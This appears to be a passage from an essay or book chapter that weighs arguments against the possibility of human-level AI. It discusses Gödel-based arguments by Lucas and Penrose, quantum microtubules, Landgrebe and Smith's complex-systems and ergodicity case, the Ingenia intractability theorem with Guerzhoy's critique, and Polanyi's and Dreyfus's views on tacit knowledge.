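These are good reasons for people to trust their reasoning, but they aren't enough for people to know that it is consistent. As Lucas himself pointed out, mathematicians once trusted naive set theory, which turned out to contain a contradiction. A contradiction may also do little harm for a long time if nobody encounters it.

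Lucas's first premise has a related weakness. Turing distinguished errors of functioning, such as an electrical fault, from errors of conclusion. A computer whose circuits follow their rules perfectly can still type a false sentence, for instance because it has generalised from too few cases, so its statements about arithmetic may be right only most of the time. Gödel's theorem does not limit what such a machine can output. Lucas replied that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still have a Gödel sentence, but nobody can know that this sentence is true without first knowing that the corrected statements are consistent.

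Some people who doubt that AI will ever match human intelligence also reject Lucas's argument. Dembski, in *Artificial Intelligence’s Homunculus Problem*, points out that people find Gödel sentences for systems that they can inspect from outside. Computers can do that too, because constructing the sentence is mechanical. But a person would need to inspect the rules of her own brain, which she can't do. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf similarly suggested in 1967 that those rules might be too complex for anyone to write out their Gödel sentence. Lucas thought that other mathematicians and computers could help. They might well help write it out, but they would still have to establish that the rules were consistent.

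### Penrose's version

Penrose's book *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) contains two arguments from Gödel's theorem. The first concludes that mathematicians do not rely on any algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that everything provable with it is true. Most readers had ignored the second, but Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it much more interesting. Penrose (1996) restated it while replying to nine critics. It goes roughly like this, in the words of an imaginary mathematician:

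1. Suppose that a formal system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle use. Call this supposition "I am F".
2. I trust my methods of proof. So if I am F, then F is sound. F′, which is F with the statement "I am F" added, is sound too.
3. Because F′ is sound, its Gödel sentence is true and has no proof in F′.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true if I am F. Since F′ contains all my methods and that supposition, it ought to contain a proof of the sentence.
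5. Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other, so I am not F. The same reasoning rules out every other formal system.

This improves on Lucas's argument because the mathematician only has to suppose that some system describes her and follow the consequences, without knowing which system it is.

The weak point is step 2. Chalmers argued that a reasoner who knows she is sound runs into contradiction for that reason alone. He and another critic, Daryl McCullough, noted that this would be true even if her reasoning were not computable. If so, the contradiction in step 5 gives no reason to reject the supposition that she is a computer, since rejecting it would not remove the contradiction.

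Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner judges statements of every kind. He restricted his argument to statements that a given computation never stops. He then described an imaginary reasoner that judges all such statements correctly, and showed that it can trust its own verdicts without contradiction. That answers the charge that self-trust is always contradictory, but his reasoner is correct by definition, and mathematicians can be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood exposed the flaw only in 1890.

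Penrose considers such mistakes irrelevant because mathematicians can correct them, and he is concerned with what people could establish in principle. He says that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. He is right that a few mistakes do not make mathematics unsound. But to match people, a machine has to match what mathematicians actually do, including their mistakes and corrections, rather than an ideal they only approach. Penrose asks how mathematicians could strive for a non-computable ideal if they were computers themselves. One possible answer is that they check each other's work and correct the errors they find, which a computer could also do.

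His other rejoinder is that it is hard to see why an unknowable algorithm for mathematics would have evolved, since the ability to go beyond the usual axioms of set theory gave our ancestors no advantage. He thinks that evolution favoured a general power of understanding, and that this power is not computable. The first claim is plausible, but a general ability can extend to new subjects and still be computable.

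Penrose expected engineers to do no better than evolution. If they produced an intelligent robot through some learning process, they would know the process even if the result were too complicated to read. The robot could then work out the formal system behind its own mathematics, and the argument would apply to the robot. Penrose anticipated the reply that the robot might make errors, and argued that some computable filter ought to be able to remove them. But for the argument to work, the robot would also have to know that the filter had caught every error.

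Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. He said that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believes that Gödel rejected the second possibility, but the theorem does not rule it out.

### How much would a machine be missing?

Even if Lucas is right, his argument leaves room for human-level machines, because human level requires a machine to equal people at *nearly* all cognitive tasks. Lucas accepts that machines might outdo people in almost every respect, and he calls the question they cannot answer niggling, even trivial. Jobs such as accounting do not require people to certify the Gödel sentences of their own minds.

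Lucas also allows that a sufficiently complicated artefact might one day have a mind and answer the Gödel question correctly, though he would no longer call it a machine. For someone forecasting what people will build, it would still count as a success.

Penrose makes a stronger claim, which does concern performance. He expects that a computer without genuine understanding would eventually fail if the questions were searching enough. For this to follow from Gödel's theorem, the ability to recognise Gödel sentences would also have to be necessary for ordinary understanding, such as following a story or diagnosing an illness. The theorem is about arithmetic and provides no evidence that this ability is necessary.

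The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a person says and does only a finite number of things in a lifetime, so some program could produce them all. Penrose replied that storing an answer to every possible series of questions would take an absurd amount of memory, and that the programmer would need to understand the questions to supply the answers. Maudlin's point shows that a suitable program exists in principle, but not that anyone could write it.

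### Quantum processes in microtubules

If people can do something uncomputable, some physical process in the brain must make it possible. Penrose doesn't think known physics contains such a process. He expects one to appear in a future theory that unites quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and particles, with the physics of large objects. McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, summarizes Penrose's thesis as the claim that artificial minds are impossible without new physics.

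Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. In their model, parts of the microtubules remain for a while in a superposition, a combination of several quantum states at once, and then settle into one state in a way that no computer could reproduce. The superposition must last long enough to affect what neurons do, but contact with surrounding molecules normally destroys a superposition very quickly, an effect physicists call decoherence.

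In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition of a neuron firing and not firing would last about $10^{-20}$ seconds, and one in a microtubule about $10^{-13}$ seconds. The brain processes involved in thinking take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second, so even the microtubule figure is at least ten billion times too short. Hameroff and two colleagues replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed a different model from theirs. Their own calculation gave $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds, still at least ten times too short, and they suggested that ordered water around the microtubules might make the superposition last long enough.

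Critics had doubted the biology earlier as well. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the proposal, and Penrose and Hameroff accused them of factual errors. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stanley Klein objected in 1995 that the brain is too warm and its proteins too floppy for quantum effects to be easy to find. Penrose accepts that neurons fire in the ordinary, non-quantum way, so the microtubules would have to act by altering synapses. Klein could find no account in which changing a synapse required quantum mechanics.

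Some experiments suggest that microtubules have a role in consciousness. In 2024 Sana Khan and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules, and the rats took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. The result fits Hameroff's view of how anaesthetics work, but it also fits non-quantum explanations. It is also evidence about consciousness rather than about what the rats could compute.

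Even if superpositions did last in the brain, that wouldn't show that it does anything uncomputable. Quantum computers use superpositions and can do some tasks much faster, but they can't solve the halting problem or any other problem that a Turing machine can't. Penrose needs a new law of nature that is uncomputable, and he admits that "this theory has yet to be discovered". If someone did discover it, engineers could try to build devices that used the same process, so his argument would rule out human-level computers of the present kind but not all human-level machines.

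### The nervous system is continuous

A digital computer moves between separate states, whereas the signals in a nervous system can vary smoothly. A slight error in the size of one nerve impulse may make a large difference to the next. So perhaps a computer, which has to round everything off, could never keep matching a brain's behavior.

Turing agreed that the nervous system is not a discrete machine, but thought that the difference would not matter in his imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a computer from a person by their typed answers. He illustrated this with the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with smoothly varying quantities. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would print when asked for the value of π. It could still give the right sort of answer by choosing at random with suitable probabilities:

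| Answer | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

A questioner would find it very hard to tell which machine was answering.

The same applies to people. A doctor asked about the same patient on two mornings may choose different words, and neither answer is the only correct one. A machine matches her if its answers are as good as hers, even if it can't predict which ones she will give. The objection would be stronger if people's abilities depended on unlimited precision. But brains are noisy, and differences too small to be distinguished from the noise can't carry much useful information.

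### Can a computer simulate any physical object?

The argument that a computer could do whatever the brain does starts from physics. The ordinary Church-Turing thesis holds only that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following rules with pencil and paper. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a much stronger principle, now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every physical system that could exist with finite resources. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems, so Deutsch's universal machine is a quantum computer.

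Landgrebe and Smith set out the argument in order to reject it:

1. The brain is a physical system of the kind that the principle covers.
2. Physical laws govern how its state changes, and by the principle a universal quantum computer can simulate those changes as precisely as anyone likes.
3. So nothing in principle prevents a computer from simulating a brain. If the simulation has suitable inputs and outputs, it can do what the brain does.

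Landgrebe and Smith first object that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that physics provides only incomplete models of nature, which mostly suit artificial or idealised conditions. This is correct, so the argument can't prove that a brain is computable. But if the brain is not computable, the principle must be false, and nobody has found a physical process that violates it. Landgrebe and Smith, who are materialists, don't claim to have found one.

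They put more weight on what a simulation would need. In quantum mechanics, the following operator turns the state of an isolated system at the start into its state after a time $t$:

$$U(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}$$

Here $\hbar$ is a constant of nature, and $H$ describes the energies of the particles and the forces between them. To apply the formula to a brain, a programmer would need $H$ and the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, as well as a description of the brain's surroundings, since the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with them. Nobody has these data or any way to measure them.

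As an objection to copying a brain particle by particle, this is decisive for the foreseeable future. It doesn't show that a less detailed program would fall short. Landgrebe and Smith note that intoxication impairs the brain, so some physical details clearly matter. But people keep their language and their professional skills through a night's sleep or a mild fever, while the states of vast numbers of particles change. A program with those skills wouldn't have to reproduce every particle. (Whether anyone could find such a program is the subject of Landgrebe and Smith's main argument.)

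Finally, they object that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open, changing environment. People can't reliably predict such an environment either. They cope by noticing what has happened and responding, and a simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones could do the same.

### The brain as an existence proof

A simpler argument, which doesn't rely on simulation, is that human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so the laws of physics allow a physical object to have general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith can accept this because they are materialists, and Penrose can accept it because any unknown physics at work in the brain is still physics.

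The existence argument is more secure than the simulation argument because it doesn't depend on Deutsch's principle, but its conclusion is weaker. It refutes the claim that general intelligence requires an immaterial soul. It leaves open whether a digital computer could be generally intelligent, or only something built much more like a brain. The simulation argument, if its premises are true, shows that a programmable computer would be enough.

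Neither argument shows that people can build the machine. Sustained nuclear fusion is physically possible, since it happens in the Sun, and physicists know the relevant laws well, yet engineers have spent decades trying to build a fusion power station. Evolution produced the brain over hundreds of millions of years and left no design that anyone could read.

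## If the brain is computable, could anyone find the program?

If a computer could in principle do everything the brain does, then some program would give a machine human abilities, but people might still be unable to find it. There are about $10^{301}$ possible programs that are 1,000 bits long, which is about the length of one sentence, and a program with human abilities would surely be far longer. There are two arguments that the search is hopeless. The first is that a program has to contain a model of whatever it imitates, and brains and their surroundings are too complex for anyone to model. The second is a mathematical proof that learning such a program from examples would take an astronomical amount of time.

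### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, a book that appeared in 2022 and in a second edition in 2025, set out the first argument roughly as follows:

1. AGI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to people's.
2. The only way to build such technology is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
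3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. Therefore AGI is impossible.

They intend the conclusion to cover every kind of software anyone might invent, and don't expect machines to reach even the general ability of a crow.

Landgrebe and Smith call a system complex when its parts and what they do change over time, the effect of one part depends on the others and on the surroundings, and a constant supply of energy keeps the system from settling down. A mechanical clock is merely complicated, because each of its many parts keeps the same function and a few equations describe how they all move. *Computers will not acquire general intelligence* (Fjelland, 2024), a largely favourable review of their book, repeats one of its examples,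 the archaeon. It is among the simplest living things, yet more than 100,000 molecules interact inside it, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can model the whole.

Conversation is another of their examples. A program that talks like a person has to pause for the right length before it answers. That length depends on whether the occasion is a cocktail party or a memorial dinner, how emotional it is, and whether the other person has just looked at his phone. People judge this without effort, but Landgrebe and Smith don't think anyone could write down a model that covers it.

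### When averages mislead

In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith rest the argument on the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if one case, followed for long enough, has the same average as a great many cases taken at once. Throwing one die a million times gives an average of about 3.5, and so does throwing a million dice once. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time, the condition is

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

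The left side is the average along a single history, and $E[X]$ is the average over all possible histories. In a non-ergodic process the two differ, or the average along a single history never converges. What happens in one history then depends on where it started and what has happened since.

Water in an undisturbed bottle is ergodic. In the long run each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so you can learn as much by watching one molecule for long enough as by taking a snapshot of them all. This is no longer true if the bottle is heated or shaken.

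Landgrebe and Smith borrow a second example from Ole Peters, who studies ergodicity in economics. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average factor per round is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.6 = 1.05$$

which looks like growth of 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once has $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$ of what she started with. Her typical factor per round is therefore $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5%. Over many rounds the two figures move far apart. For players who start with 100 dollars:

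| Rounds | Average wealth of all players (dollars) | Wealth of the median player (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 90 |
| 10 | 163 | 59 |
| 100 | 13,150 | 0.52 |

After 100 rounds, only about one player in seven has more than she started with. The average is high because a few players win enormous amounts. Roughly one player in 25,000 wins at least 70 of the 100 rounds, and 70 wins turn 100 dollars into 47 million. Someone who looked only at the average would recommend the gamble, even though it ruins most players.

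The gamble isn't hard to model, because the odds never change, and a program that knows them can play well. If it stakes only a quarter of its wealth each round, a win multiplies its wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. The typical factor per round is then about 1.006, so the program slowly gets richer. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the gamble is too simple to represent real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. If so, their argument depends on that lack of regularity and not just on non-ergodicity. But human life has many regularities. People sleep at night, flu returns in winter, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that language models have captured most of correct grammar.

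### Why a changing world makes learning harder

Training reduces a network's average error on its examples, but users care about its expected error on the cases it meets later:

$$R(f) = E_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\ell(f(x),\,y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of cases, or how often each kind of case occurs, and $\ell$ again measures how far the network's answer is from the right one. The error on the training examples is a good estimate of $R(f)$ only if the later cases follow the same distribution. When they don't, which is called distribution shift, a low training error doesn't guarantee a low $R(f)$. For example, a system trained to predict traffic using data from ten ordinary years would have no examples from the first week of a pandemic lockdown.

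Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodic processes produce such shifts. They regard human intelligence and its surroundings as non-ergodic, so they conclude that no sample of human behaviour can be adequate and that a machine trained on one will always meet cases its training did not cover.

But non-ergodicity is different from distribution shift. Peters's gamble is non-ergodic, yet its odds are the same in every round. A system that learned only from summer data meets a distribution shift in winter, even though the seasons repeat reliably. So even if human life is non-ergodic, Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that it keeps changing in ways that would defeat any learner.

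Having no guarantee of success is also very different from failing. Someone who learned to drive in Oslo has no guarantee of managing in Rome, but she probably will, because much of what she learned still applies. How much a shift harms performance depends on what the learner has learned. A pupil who has practised addition only on numbers below a thousand can add larger ones if she has learned the method, but not if she has memorised the answers.

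Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with constantly renewed questions will show that machines can't cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (Tokens are the pieces into which a language model divides text.) Taken literally, this is false, because almost any long message to a chatbot is a sequence that nobody has written before, and chatbots often answer sensibly. The prediction is more plausible if it concerns unfamiliar kinds of problems, and benchmarks made of new problems can test that.

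### A suitable network exists, but can training find it?

Defenders of neural networks sometimes answer that a large enough network can imitate anything. They have in mind the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Take any continuous function $f$ whose inputs stay within fixed limits, and any margin of error $\varepsilon$, however small. Then there is a network with a single hidden layer,

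$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

whose output is within $\varepsilon$ of $f(x)$ for every permitted input. The adjustable numbers are in $A$, $b$ and $C$, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve, often S-shaped, that turns the total reaching each unit into the unit's output. Each unit contributes one small step or bend, and enough of them together can follow any curve. So if intelligent behaviour is a continuous function from situations to responses, some network reproduces it as closely as anyone likes.

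Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorem doesn't show that training on limited data would find the right numbers. They add that it requires inputs within fixed limits, whereas life is open-ended, and that it assumes a stable function to imitate, which may not exist in a non-ergodic world.

The open-endedness of life is less of a problem than Landgrebe and Smith suggest. A camera image has a fixed number of dots, each between black and full brightness, so the possible images stay within fixed limits however much the world changes. An unchanging function can also deal with a changing world, just as a thermostat follows the same rule in all weather. If the right response depends on past events, the input can include a record of them. But Landgrebe and Smith are right about training, because the theorem, like the argument from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, shows at most that a suitable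 program exists.

### People cope without complete models

Landgrebe and Smith grant that a human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", an ability they equate with intelligence. But a brain doesn't contain a complete model of the weather, the economy or other people's brains. A sailor copes with a storm by watching the waves and adjusting the sails, without calculating where every wave will be. If rough models and constant correction are enough for people, the lack of complete models doesn't by itself show that machines will fail.

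In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a reply to the book, Rapaport (2023) argues that a model must be incomplete to be useful. He takes the idea from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who wrote in 1985 that someone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. A balloonist, for instance, doesn't need to know the path of every atom in the hot gas, and would find the information distracting.

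Rapaport also quotes the book's warning that any approximation of a complex system will deviate exponentially from the real one. This is a serious problem for a single long-range forecast, but much less serious for a machine that keeps making new observations, as the sailor does.

Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people cope because their brains are complex systems too, whereas a computer merely runs a model. They would then have to show that only a complex system can cope with complex surroundings, and that no computer could be complex in the relevant way. They also overstate how well people do without preparation. Adults have decades of experience, yet few foresee a financial crash or act wisely in the first minutes of an earthquake.

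### Does AGI require a copy of the brain?

If machines can cope without complete models of their surroundings, the argument has to rely on its second step, the claim that only an emulation of the brain could be an AGI. But Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI doesn't require emulation. It includes any AI that deals with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do.

Rapaport thinks most AI researchers want only to simulate human abilities, by whatever method works, not to emulate the brain. People also differ, so there is no standard brain to copy, and a machine would only have to fall somewhere within the human range. Rapaport compares the book's argument to claiming that only a ladder could reach the moon and that no ladder is long enough.

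Rapaport also objects that Landgrebe and Smith require machines to be more reliable than people. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which no human driver has. Rapaport would count serious accidents and ask only for fewer of them. Landgrebe and Smith also predict that talking machines will miss puns or ask a routine question when someone is crying for help, but people sometimes make both mistakes too.

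The book's claims about language are specific enough to test. Landgrebe and Smith thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data that a network would need to respond appropriately to any given conversation. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and by July 2023 Rapaport thought that it arguably did respond appropriately, though he denied that it understood what it said. Fjelland was less impressed and predicted that chatbots would always be unreliable, because a computer is not in the world and can't tell an object from a representation of it. But even an unreliable chatbot is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody could begin to collect the data.

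Fjelland accepts the book's case against AGI but not its title, because he thinks machines might do great harm without general intelligence. In his summary, the book's central premise is that nobody can construct complete mathematical models of complex systems. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out AGI unless AGI needs complete models. Fjelland allows that people can model parts of such systems and that AI can emulate those parts. He would have to show that no collection of such parts could ever be good enough for AGI.

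### Has anyone proved that the models cannot exist?

Rapaport thinks the book, too, infers "cannot" from "is not". He says its evidence supports the claim that no known mathematical method can model complex systems (an "epistemic cannot"), but its conclusion requires that no such method could exist (a "logical cannot").

Landgrebe and Smith say that AGI is logically impossible, and they give the halting problem as an example of this kind of impossibility. But Rapaport finds no proof in their book like the one for the halting problem. The book also compares AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but perpetual motion would break well-established laws of physics, and nobody has named a law that AGI would break.

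Landgrebe and Smith base their argument instead on the size of the advance needed. They say it would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never be possible. They also recall that two papers Andrei Kolmogorov published in 1941 raised hopes of understanding turbulence mathematically, but researchers later gave up those hopes.

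This is good evidence that the problem is very hard, but even great physicists can be wrong about what later mathematicians will discover. Not all specialists share the pessimism. In a 2018 textbook that Landgrebe and Smith cite, Stefan Thurner and colleagues describe complex systems as algorithmic and reject the view that nobody will ever understand them. Engineers also manage without exact solutions. They build aircraft that fly safely, although nobody can calculate every detail of the turbulent air around them.

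To repair the argument, Landgrebe and Smith would have to replace its second step. They would need to pick a task that people can do, show that any program equally good at it must contain a certain amount of information about some complex system, and show that no feasible amount of observation could supply that information. But a child starts with a genome that would fit into less than a gigabyte of computer memory (though it takes a living cell to read it) and adds a limited number of years of experience. Together these supply enough information for every task that people can do.

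### A theorem about learning from people

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no learning method could find the program in a realistic amount of time. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. She can draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and she may use any learning method that exists or ever will exist.

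They call her task AI-by-Learning. A situation $s$ is a string of up to $n$ zeros and ones, so $n$ measures how complicated situations can be. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ contains the behaviours that a person might show in situation $s$. Dr Ingenia has a way of drawing examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of situations and behaviours, and enough memory for a program of length $K$. She has to find a program no longer than $K$, for an algorithm $A$ that with probability at least $\delta(n)$ satisfies

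$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction $|B_s|/|B|$ is the chance of picking a human behaviour at random, so the algorithm has to do better than chance by at least $\epsilon(n)$. Both $\epsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ can be tiny, as long as they don't shrink faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. Suppose there are four possible behaviours, only one of which is human. With $n = 100$ and $d = 2$, an algorithm that is right 25.01% of the time would be good enough, and Dr Ingenia's method would need to find such an algorithm only once in 10,000 attempts.

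The Ingenia theorem, as van Rooij and colleagues call it, is that even this undemanding task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$, and intractable if no method does. The difference grows quickly with $n$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$. A supercomputer doing $10^{18}$ steps a second would finish a million steps almost instantly, but $10^{30}$ steps would take it about 40,000 years. At $n = 200$, $2^n$ steps would take far longer than the age of the universe.

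An intractable problem can still be solvable in principle, and small cases of it may be easy. Van Rooij and colleagues show that AI-by-Learning is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large family of difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist, but nobody has proved it, so the theorem depends on that assumption.

### How the proof works

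The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara showed to be intractable in 2022. Someone supplies examples that each pair a string $x$ of $n$ bits with a single bit $y$, and promises that one of two statements is true:

- Some fast program of length at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ every time.
- No program of length at most $k$, fast or slow, predicts $y$ noticeably better than a coin toss does.

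The task is to decide which statement is true. It sounds easy to tell perfection from guesswork, but the perfect program may be extremely hard to find, and failing to find it doesn't prove that there is none. The proof then works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that there is a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating each $x$ as a situation and each $y$ as what a person did.
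3. Test the resulting program on fresh examples. Repeat the whole process many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, a perfect program must exist, because otherwise no program could do so well. If it doesn't, there is very probably no perfect program, because the method would almost certainly have found something better than chance.
5. All these steps are fast, so together they make a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Since there is no such method, there is no fast method for AI-by-Learning either.

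van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They don't think that building one ability at a time would help, because combining the parts would then be intractable. As for systems that already seem human, they reply that anyone who thinks so has not tested the system critically enough. This last reply makes it hard for experience to count against the theorem, so it is especially important to check whether the proof really applies to people.

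### Is the proof about human behaviour?

Michael Guerzhoy, of the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that it does not. He objects to step 2, where data from Perfect-vs-Chance stand in for human behaviour. The step works only if Dr Ingenia's method can learn from every distribution a fast program could sample from. But she needs a method that learns from human behaviour, and such a method might fail completely on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance.

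Computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that fast methods can't learn every function that is quick to compute. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly work backwards from the output. Nobody has shown that human behaviour contains such a function. Human behaviour has a lot of structure, since chess players follow the rules of chess and speakers mostly follow those of grammar.

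Guerzhoy tests the proof by applying it to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs labelled with what they show. If "situation" means a photograph and "behaviour" means its label, the mathematics of the proof stays the same, because none of it is specific to people. The proof would then show that learning to label ImageNet is intractable, yet Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained a network to do it in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial. Replying that these tasks are narrow wouldn't help, because the proof never uses the breadth of human behaviour.

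Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one people could make about SAT, a well-known hard problem. The question in SAT is whether a formula such as "(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D)" can be made true by setting each letter to true or false. No known method answers this quickly for every formula, but one is always fast when no bracket contains more than two letters. So a particular formula may be easy even though SAT as a whole is hard. In the same way, learning from arbitrary data is hard, but human behaviour may be one of the easier cases. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has shown that it isn't.

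Guerzhoy says that van Rooij and her colleagues consider it important that their proof covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from. He answers that this restriction excludes too little, because a fast program can also produce endless ungrammatical strings that no person would be likely to say.

Van Rooij and Guest repeated the claim in 2026, in an article for *Current Directions in Psychological Science* that warns psychologists against replacing human thinking with AI. Radboud University's press release for the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij as saying that "AI systems can never be sufficiently trained to reach human-level cognition". She adds that they won't get close even if companies keep spending astronomical resources on them. Her claim is stronger than the 2024 conclusion, which was about the next few decades. In the release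 she cites the earlier research in support but doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. Some of the advice to psychologists is sound even if the theorem fails. Guest points out that it's possible to predict what people do without explaining it, just as tide tables predicted the tides long before anyone understood them.

### What would repair the theorem?

A proof about people would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough to show that the behaviour includes cases that are hard to learn. It would also have to cover situations of unlimited size, because mathematicians define intractability by how the work grows as problems get larger. Real people have limited memories and lifespans, so it isn't obvious how they would behave in a situation a billion times as complicated as any they have met.

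Guerzhoy considers a possible shortcut, which is to include people's written working in the data. With pen and paper, people can carry out algorithms, perhaps including ones that scramble information beyond recovery. A learner could not work out such an algorithm from the inputs and final answers alone. But the working is human behaviour too, and including it may make learning much easier. Leaving it out could make the problem impossible without making it interesting. For example, no learner could predict the messages of someone who uses a secret random key, but people can't do that either.

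The proof would also have to account for the assumptions that engineers build into a learning method (its inductive biases). The networks that first did well on ImageNet look for the same small patterns in every part of a picture. This suits photographs, where a cat may appear in any corner, and it makes learning much easier. Some other assumption might suit human behaviour in the same way. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find it, but he knows of no proof that finding it is impossible.

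Even a sound proof of this kind would be about human-like behaviour, not human-level performance. In AI-by-Learning, a response counts as correct only if a person might have given it, so a machine that found better treatments than any doctor could fail the test. In addition, Dr Ingenia's only data are examples of what people do, whereas a system that learns by trial and reward also learns from the results of its own attempts.

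Children are a problem for any such theorem because they learn from far fewer examples than today's machines need. Evolution gives them a good starting point, so to show that machines can't learn human behaviour in a feasible time, van Rooij and colleagues would have to prove that engineers could never find one as good.

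## Can a machine acquire know-how that people cannot put into words?

A child learns to walk, catch a ball and tell when her father is joking without anyone giving her the rules. Most adults who can do these things couldn't write the rules down. If a machine has only what people can write down for it, such skills seem out of its reach, and human-level performance seems to need many of them. This argument is the most common defence of premise H3, that people cannot put into a machine everything it would need.

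### Polanyi's bicycle

Michael Polanyi, a chemist and philosopher, introduced the term "tacit knowledge" in the 1950s. Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, retells one of his examples, riding a bicycle. A rider who starts to fall to the left turns the handlebar to the left, which sends the bicycle into a gentle curve and brings it upright again. Physics determines how tight the curve must be. For a bicycle moving at speed $v$ and leaning at an angle $\theta$ from upright, the radius $r$ of the curve that balances the lean is given by

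$$\frac{1}{r} = \frac{g\tan\theta}{v^2}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres a second, a rider who leans by 5 degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed she needs one of about 7 metres. Few cyclists know the formula, and learning it wouldn't make them better at cycling.

Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". He thought that science also depends on skills people cannot put into words, since physicists learn to do experiments from people who already can, not just from textbooks.

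### Dreyfus on skill and situation

Hubert Dreyfus used tacit knowledge to argue against AI. The RAND Corporation hired him as a consultant in 1964, and his critical report there grew into a book published in 1972. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, held that minds and computers both produce intelligent behaviour by manipulating symbols according to formal rules, as Dreyfus and Dreyfus (Hubert and his brother Stuart) explain. Hubert's target was programs built on this idea. They stored facts as explicit statements and applied hand-written rules to them, with rules of thumb to shorten the search for a solution.

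Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do*, argued that skilled people don't work by following rules. A learner driver follows rules slowly and awkwardly until control passes to her body. He didn't think the rules had merely become unconscious, because the skill is much more flexible than the rules were. He regarded perception as a bodily skill too. Someone who thinks an apple is wax sees the haze on its skin as dust, while someone who thinks it is fresh sees the same haze as moisture. A program that builds up from neutral details to the whole therefore works in the wrong order, because how the details look depends on the whole.

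Dreyfus also asked how a program could tell which facts matter. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher Charles Taylor, a man betting on a horse race reads that the jockey's mother died yesterday and sees at once that this could affect the race. A program might contain the fact that people often do badly after a bereavement, but nobody would have filed it under horse racing. The program can't check every fact it stores, because it would never finish, but if it ignores most of them it will sometimes miss one that matters. Dreyfus thought that people avoid the problem because their bodies, needs and purposes have already organised the situation for them.

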